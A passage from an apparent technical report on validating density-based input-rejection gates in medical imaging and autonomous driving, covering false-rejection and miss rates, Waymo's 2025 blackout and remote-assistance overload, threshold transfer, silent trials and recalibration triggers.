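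Two international documents shape these arguments. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault, when the system can't cope with a situation such as low sun blinding a camera. Manufacturers following it look for conditions that trigger such hazards, show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring after release. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends safety work to AI components, including their training data and their behaviour in use. A density-based gate can be one of the safeguards, but neither document sets limits on its false rejection rate or miss rate, so the manufacturer has to choose and defend them.

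### When a whole fleet asks for help

The response to an alarm can fail even if the monitor works as intended. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Although these requests do not come from a density-based gate, they show that a fallback can fail when many vehicles need it at once.

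The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, not all of them at dark signals. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

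The overload also reached the second backup, Waymo's phone line for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times and in one case waited 53 minutes on hold, as KTVU reported in *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure", not an apparent software failure in the cars. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so it could matter which car got help first.

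A fallback that relies on remote workers can quickly run out of capacity. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 vehicles (Waymo, 2026). If each request took 30 seconds, a figure chosen only for illustration, they could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or 2.8 per vehicle. If requests arrived 20% faster than that, 1,680 would be waiting after an hour, and a new one would wait 12 minutes to reach a worker.

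If a fleet sent SelfOracle's alarms to those workers, the 2.4 false alarms per vehicle per hour at the 1% setting would take up 86% of their time on an ordinary day. If 829 of the vehicles then entered conditions like the simulator's altered weather, each would raise about 46 separate false alarms an hour, and the fleet would send roughly five times as many requests as the workers could answer. In practice, cars waiting for an answer would send fewer new requests, but they would be standing in traffic. The real rate of requests is unknown because none of seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

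For a gate, the dark signals were a change in valid inputs. The cars could handle most of them, so the extra requests were more like false rejections than a rise in the invalid-input rate. Waymo's repairs are consistent with this interpretation. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars the cause of the dark signals and reduces the number of requests. A sudden rise in these requests also triggers an internal alert, so staff can act before a queue forms.

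Those fixes applied only to power cuts. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after cars stopped on flooded streets and blocked intersections, as Engadget reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Six months earlier, it had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio.

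## How the two domains differ, and what a threshold needs before it moves between them

A CT program may receive two scans an hour, while a gate in a car evaluates 1,200 three-second windows in the same time. A false rejection rate of 5% would mean one unnecessary check every ten hours in the hospital and one unnecessary alarm every minute in the car.

No published study appears to have tested the same density-based gate in both domains. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists them as separate applications, with the goal of finding previously unseen obstacles or traffic situations in driving and unknown diseases or anomalies in medical images. Researchers have used reconstruction error in both, but with different models, data and thresholds. Any comparison therefore has to combine results from separate studies.

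### How often invalid inputs arrive

In a hospital, π depends on where the gate sits and what counts as invalid. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* evaluated a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. The program refused or failed to analyse 61 of 5,042 consecutive scans. Of those 61, 27 (0.5% of all scans) showed the wrong part of the body, and the other 34 were unexplained.

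That 0.5% is a minimum, because some unsuitable scans got through. Radiologists reviewed 107 randomly chosen scans in which the program had found no clot, and one showed only the base of the lungs. With a sample this small, the true share of unsuitable scans in that group could be anywhere from 0.02% to 5.1%.

If the gate also has to catch poor images, π is much higher. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of eye-screening programs in use, found that 3% to 24% of images were ungradable. According to *Image Reject Patterns in Computed Radiography*, a Ghanaian radiology department rejected 16.5% of its X-ray images, with rates from 1.8% for ankles to 34.9% for skulls and sinuses. A gate at the X-ray machine would receive all of the rejected images, but a later gate would receive few of them if staff had already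 retaken them.

The definition matters even more in *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting*, where the software rejected 63% of 2,697 abdominal CT studies because their slices had the wrong thickness or were uneven. A radiologist may have been able to read many of those scans.

There is no comparable figure for driving. In SelfOracle's simulated bad weather, 5.7% of windows came before a misbehaviour, but the researchers had chosen that weather to cause misbehaviours. The rate at which robotaxis ask for help would give a rough indication, but the companies keep it secret. The calculations below assume that 0.01% of windows are invalid, or about one every eight hours of driving.

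### The domains side by side

The hospital volume in the table comes from the abdominal CT system, which received 45 studies a day. For driving, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and more than four million miles a week, or about 190 miles per vehicle per day. At an assumed average speed of 20 miles per hour, each vehicle drives roughly ten hours a day.

| | Medical imaging | Autonomous driving |
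|---|---|---|
| Unit of decision | One image, scan or visit | A time window, here three seconds |
| Inputs per hour | About 2 for one CT program, averaged over day and night | 1,200 per car |
| Plausible π | 0.5% for wrong body parts in *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*; 3% to 24% for ungradable eye images in *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* | Unknown; 0.01% is an assumption |
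| Dependence between inputs | Moderate: patients differ, but share scanners and staff | Strong: neighbouring windows show the same scene, and one storm can affect a whole fleet |
| Cost of a false rejection | A retake, a manual reading or another appointment | A needless slowdown or stop, or a remote worker's time |
| Cost of a miss | A wrong result, which a doctor may still catch | A possible crash within seconds |
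| Fallback and its capacity | Staff, who can often wait hours or days to review an image | Stopping safely, or about 70 remote workers for 3,000 cars |
| When the truth is known | Validity: as soon as someone looks. Disease: often after weeks or months | A crash: within seconds. Validity: only if someone reviews the recording |

The fallback can also be wrong. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. Several companies design their cars to pull over if they can't reach a worker in time, but this assumes the car can find a safe place to stop without help.

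### One gate from each domain at both rates

The normalizing flow that Lotfi and colleagues tested on brain MRI scans rejected 3.9% of valid scans at the threshold that caught 95% of head CT scans. SelfOracle's VAE raised false alarms in 4.6% of normal windows and predicted 77% of misbehaviours at its 5% setting. The two false rejection rates are similar, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of volume and π.

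Counting windows that come before a misbehaviour as invalid is a simplification, and the table's 77% comes from simulated bad weather. Both values of π are assumptions, though the hospital's is based on the share of wrong body parts. The second and third rows also depend on a gate keeping its error rates when it moves between domains, which is unlikely.

| Gate | Setting and assumed π | Inputs per day | Refusals per day | Rejection precision | Accepted-invalid share |
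|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Hospital, 0.5% | 45 | 2.0 | 10.9% | 0.026% |
| Flow | One car, 0.01% | 12,000 | 469 | 0.24% | 0.0005% |
| SelfOracle | Hospital, 0.5% | 45 | 2.2 | 7.8% | 0.12% |
| SelfOracle | One car, 0.01% | 12,000 | 553 | 0.17% | 0.0024% |

The flow makes only two rejections a day in the hospital, and one person can check them in a few minutes, even though about nine in ten are wrong. SelfOracle raises an alarm in the car about every 65 seconds. A fleet of 3,000 cars would produce 1.7 million alarms a day. If each alarm took a remote worker 30 seconds, as assumed earlier, Waymo's 70 workers could answer about 200,000 a day.

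The accepted-invalid share is a misleading guide to which gate is safer. It is about ten times lower for SelfOracle in a car than for the flow in the hospital, because invalid windows are assumed to be very rare. But the flow would accept one invalid scan every three months, while SelfOracle would miss about 830 dangerous windows a day across the fleet.

### Copying the threshold or the target

A threshold is meaningful only for the model and data that produced it. In the published SelfOracle example, a reconstruction error of 0.056 marks the most unusual 5% of driving images. If pixel values ranged from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the same threshold would be 3,641. The flow's score is a negative log-likelihood of a classifier's features, so 0.056 doesn't correspond to anything on its scale.

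Retraining can also change which inputs a gate rejects. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with a camera monitor based on autoencoders and similar generative networks, then drove the car towards a person lying in a parking lot. The monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, and the car made an emergency stop. After the researchers retrained the system on the recording, the monitor no longer flagged the scene. The demonstration did not measure error rates, but a threshold validated before the retraining would have needed validating again.

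A target false rejection rate is easier to copy, because engineers can compute a new threshold for it from local calibration data, but the rate may still be wrong for the new domain. If SelfOracle's alarms went to Waymo's 70 remote workers, a false-alarm rate of about 0.56% per window would take up all their time, so the fleet would need a much lower rate than the hospital's 3.9%.

A fleet that needs a very low false-alarm rate would miss many misbehaviours. SelfOracle's 1% setting cut false alarms to 0.2% of normal windows but predicted only 56% of misbehaviours. Stocco and colleagues found that at still lower targets, the false-alarm and detection rates both fell close to zero, which made the monitor useless. Such a fleet needs a better score or a less disruptive response to alarms, such as slowing down slightly before calling anyone.

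Copying the car's 0.2% target for false rejections to the hospital would also be a mistake. It would save the hospital fewer than two checks a day, or a few minutes' work. But with the normally distributed scores from the earlier example, lowering the false rejection rate from 5% to 0.2% would reduce the share of invalid scans detected from 91% to 55%.

Adding a limit on the miss rate, as one of the models from Franc and colleagues does, doesn't make a target transferable between settings, because reasonable limits for both errors depend on local volume, costs and staffing.

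### A validation sequence

The following steps apply whether a gate moves from one domain to the other or just from one hospital to the next.

1. *List the invalid inputs by type, and decide who handles each one.* A hospital might list wrong body parts, unreadable images and damaged files, while a car maker might list a blocked lens and fog too thick to see through. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends deciding in advance how staff will review unusable scans. The list should also cover valid but unfamiliar inputs, such as a person lying on the road, for which stopping was the right response even though anyone could recognise the image.
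2. *Calibrate on local valid inputs.* At 45 scans a day, a hospital can collect 500 in 11 days. A car produces 500 windows in 25 minutes, but the set should cover many drives, roads and seasons.
3. *Test on types of invalid input that nobody used for tuning*, with enough independent examples of each.
4. *Report both error rates with their intervals.* In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, the software flagged no images for poor quality, while human checkers judged 68 of them (18.6%) ungradable. Its false rejection rate was zero, but so was its detection rate. Treating the images as independent, the upper 95% limit on detection is 4.3%.
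5. *Project the results over a range of π.* For the flow, rejection precision would be 2.4% at π = 0.1% and 56% at π = 5%. Refusals would rise from 1.8 to 3.8 a day, which the same staff could still handle.
6. *Run the gate silently on live inputs and label a sample.* Its decisions are recorded but have no effect on patients or driving.
7. *Fix in advance what will trigger recalibration.* Otherwise, staff may explain away a change in the refusal rate after it happens.

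### Silent trials in hospitals

In a silent trial, also called a shadow trial, a program processes real patients' data as it arrives, but doctors don't see its output. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call the lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety a major gap.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows how much can go wrong between a program's development and its use. The trial, at a Toronto children's hospital, tested a program that predicts from infants' kidney ultrasounds whether a blocked kidney will need surgery. The program was a classifier and did not reject invalid inputs, but it had a fixed threshold, chosen on earlier data to find 90% of the blocked kidneys.

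| Test | AUROC | Blocked kidneys found | Other kidneys correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development data | 90% | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Same trial, image format corrected | 84–85% | 98–99% | 26–32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 91–92% | 97–99% | 52–54% |

In the first trial, the program classed every kidney as blocked. A team that monitored only the share of blocked kidneys found would have thought the program had improved. The patients were younger than those in the development data, and the mix of left and right kidneys differed, but adjusting for these changes hardly helped. The main cause was the file format. The development images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting the new images to JPEG restored most of the program's ability to rank kidneys.

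Even after that repair, the threshold wrongly flagged about 70% of the kidneys that didn't need surgery, compared with 31% in development. A gate's threshold could fail in the same way, because a change of format may greatly alter an image's density even if the image still looks normal to a doctor.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes another silent trial, run by Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. A program predicted how long 1,052 admitted children would stay, and researchers calculated its accuracy, precision, sensitivity and F-measure for each of six months. Monthly figures can reveal a gradual decline that an overall average would hide.

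A trial of a gate should also count how many inputs the gate refuses. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends estimating how often a program will raise alerts, along with its error rates and its results for different patient groups. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which concerns heart drugs, suggests counting how often a model is given data from patients it isn't designed for, which is close to estimating π.

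Silent trials measure false rejections much better than misses. In 60 days, the CT hospital would receive about 2,700 scans, of which only 13 or 14 would be invalid at the assumed π of 0.5%. Even if the gate caught all 13, its miss rate could be as high as 21%. Finding no invalid scans among 300 randomly chosen accepted ones would show only that less than 1% of accepted scans are invalid, which would be true even without a gate.

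Reviewers can use their time better by checking every refused scan and sampling more heavily from accepted scans whose scores are close to the threshold. They then have to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They should still check some accepted scans with low scores, since some of these can be invalid too. The tests on collected invalid images remain the main evidence about misses.

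### Shadow running in cars

Shadow running is harder in a car because the car's actions change what its cameras record next. *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021) presents a method in which a person or an existing system drives while a virtual car runs in the background. The virtual car receives data from the real sensors and makes its own decisions, but it can't steer or brake the real car.

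If the virtual car turns left while the real one goes straight, the real sensors no longer record what the virtual car's sensors would. Wang's method recalculates the positions of surrounding objects relative to the virtual car and gives each virtual car a limited lifetime. A measure of danger triggers the recording, and a buffer keeps the data from just before the trigger.

Wang, Storms and Winner illustrated the method with two simulated cases and one real one in *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (2022). In *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles* (2024), Wang, Storms and colleagues used altered images to adapt it to a program that detects lane markings. They also ran field experiments with pedestrians crossing a road. Running several virtual cars with different starting states helped uncover unsafe situations,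 especially ones where the system was prone to detect objects that weren't there.

These studies look for dangerous situations, whereas validating a gate means measuring its error rates. Engineers can measure false rejections without a virtual car by running the gate on real camera images and having people judge afterwards whether the images were valid. But if engineers define a correct alarm as one that comes before a crash, they need to know what the automated car would have done, because a human driver may have avoided a crash that the automated car would not have.

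Cars produce far more data than a hospital, but many of their windows record the same event and so aren't independent evidence. At the assumed π of 0.01%, 100 cars would record about 3,600 invalid windows in 30 days. If a typical fog bank or blocked lens lasts one minute, those windows come from only about 180 events. Engineers should count events rather than windows when they estimate the miss rate. If one storm affects many cars, there are even fewer independent cases.

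### What should trigger recalibration

Some triggers are known events, such as a new scanner or camera, a software update, a different image format or a retrained generative model. After any of these, engineers should recalibrate and retest the gate before relying on it.

Other changes appear only in the refusal counts. In the hospital example, the flow should refuse about 59 of 1,350 scans in 30 days, roughly 52 valid and 6 invalid. If scans are independent, the total will rarely fall below 37 or rise above 81 by chance, so the hospital could set those limits before the gate goes live. It needs the lower limit because fewer refusals can mean that more invalid scans are getting through.

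*Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* reports that the share of scans a program failed to process fell from 13 of 59 to 6 of 46, and suggests that the program's compatibility or stability had improved. With samples this small, chance could easily explain the difference.

When the number of refused scans crosses a limit, someone has to look at them before changing the threshold. If the extra refusals are valid scans, the hospital needs new calibration data. If they are invalid, it should find out where they come from.
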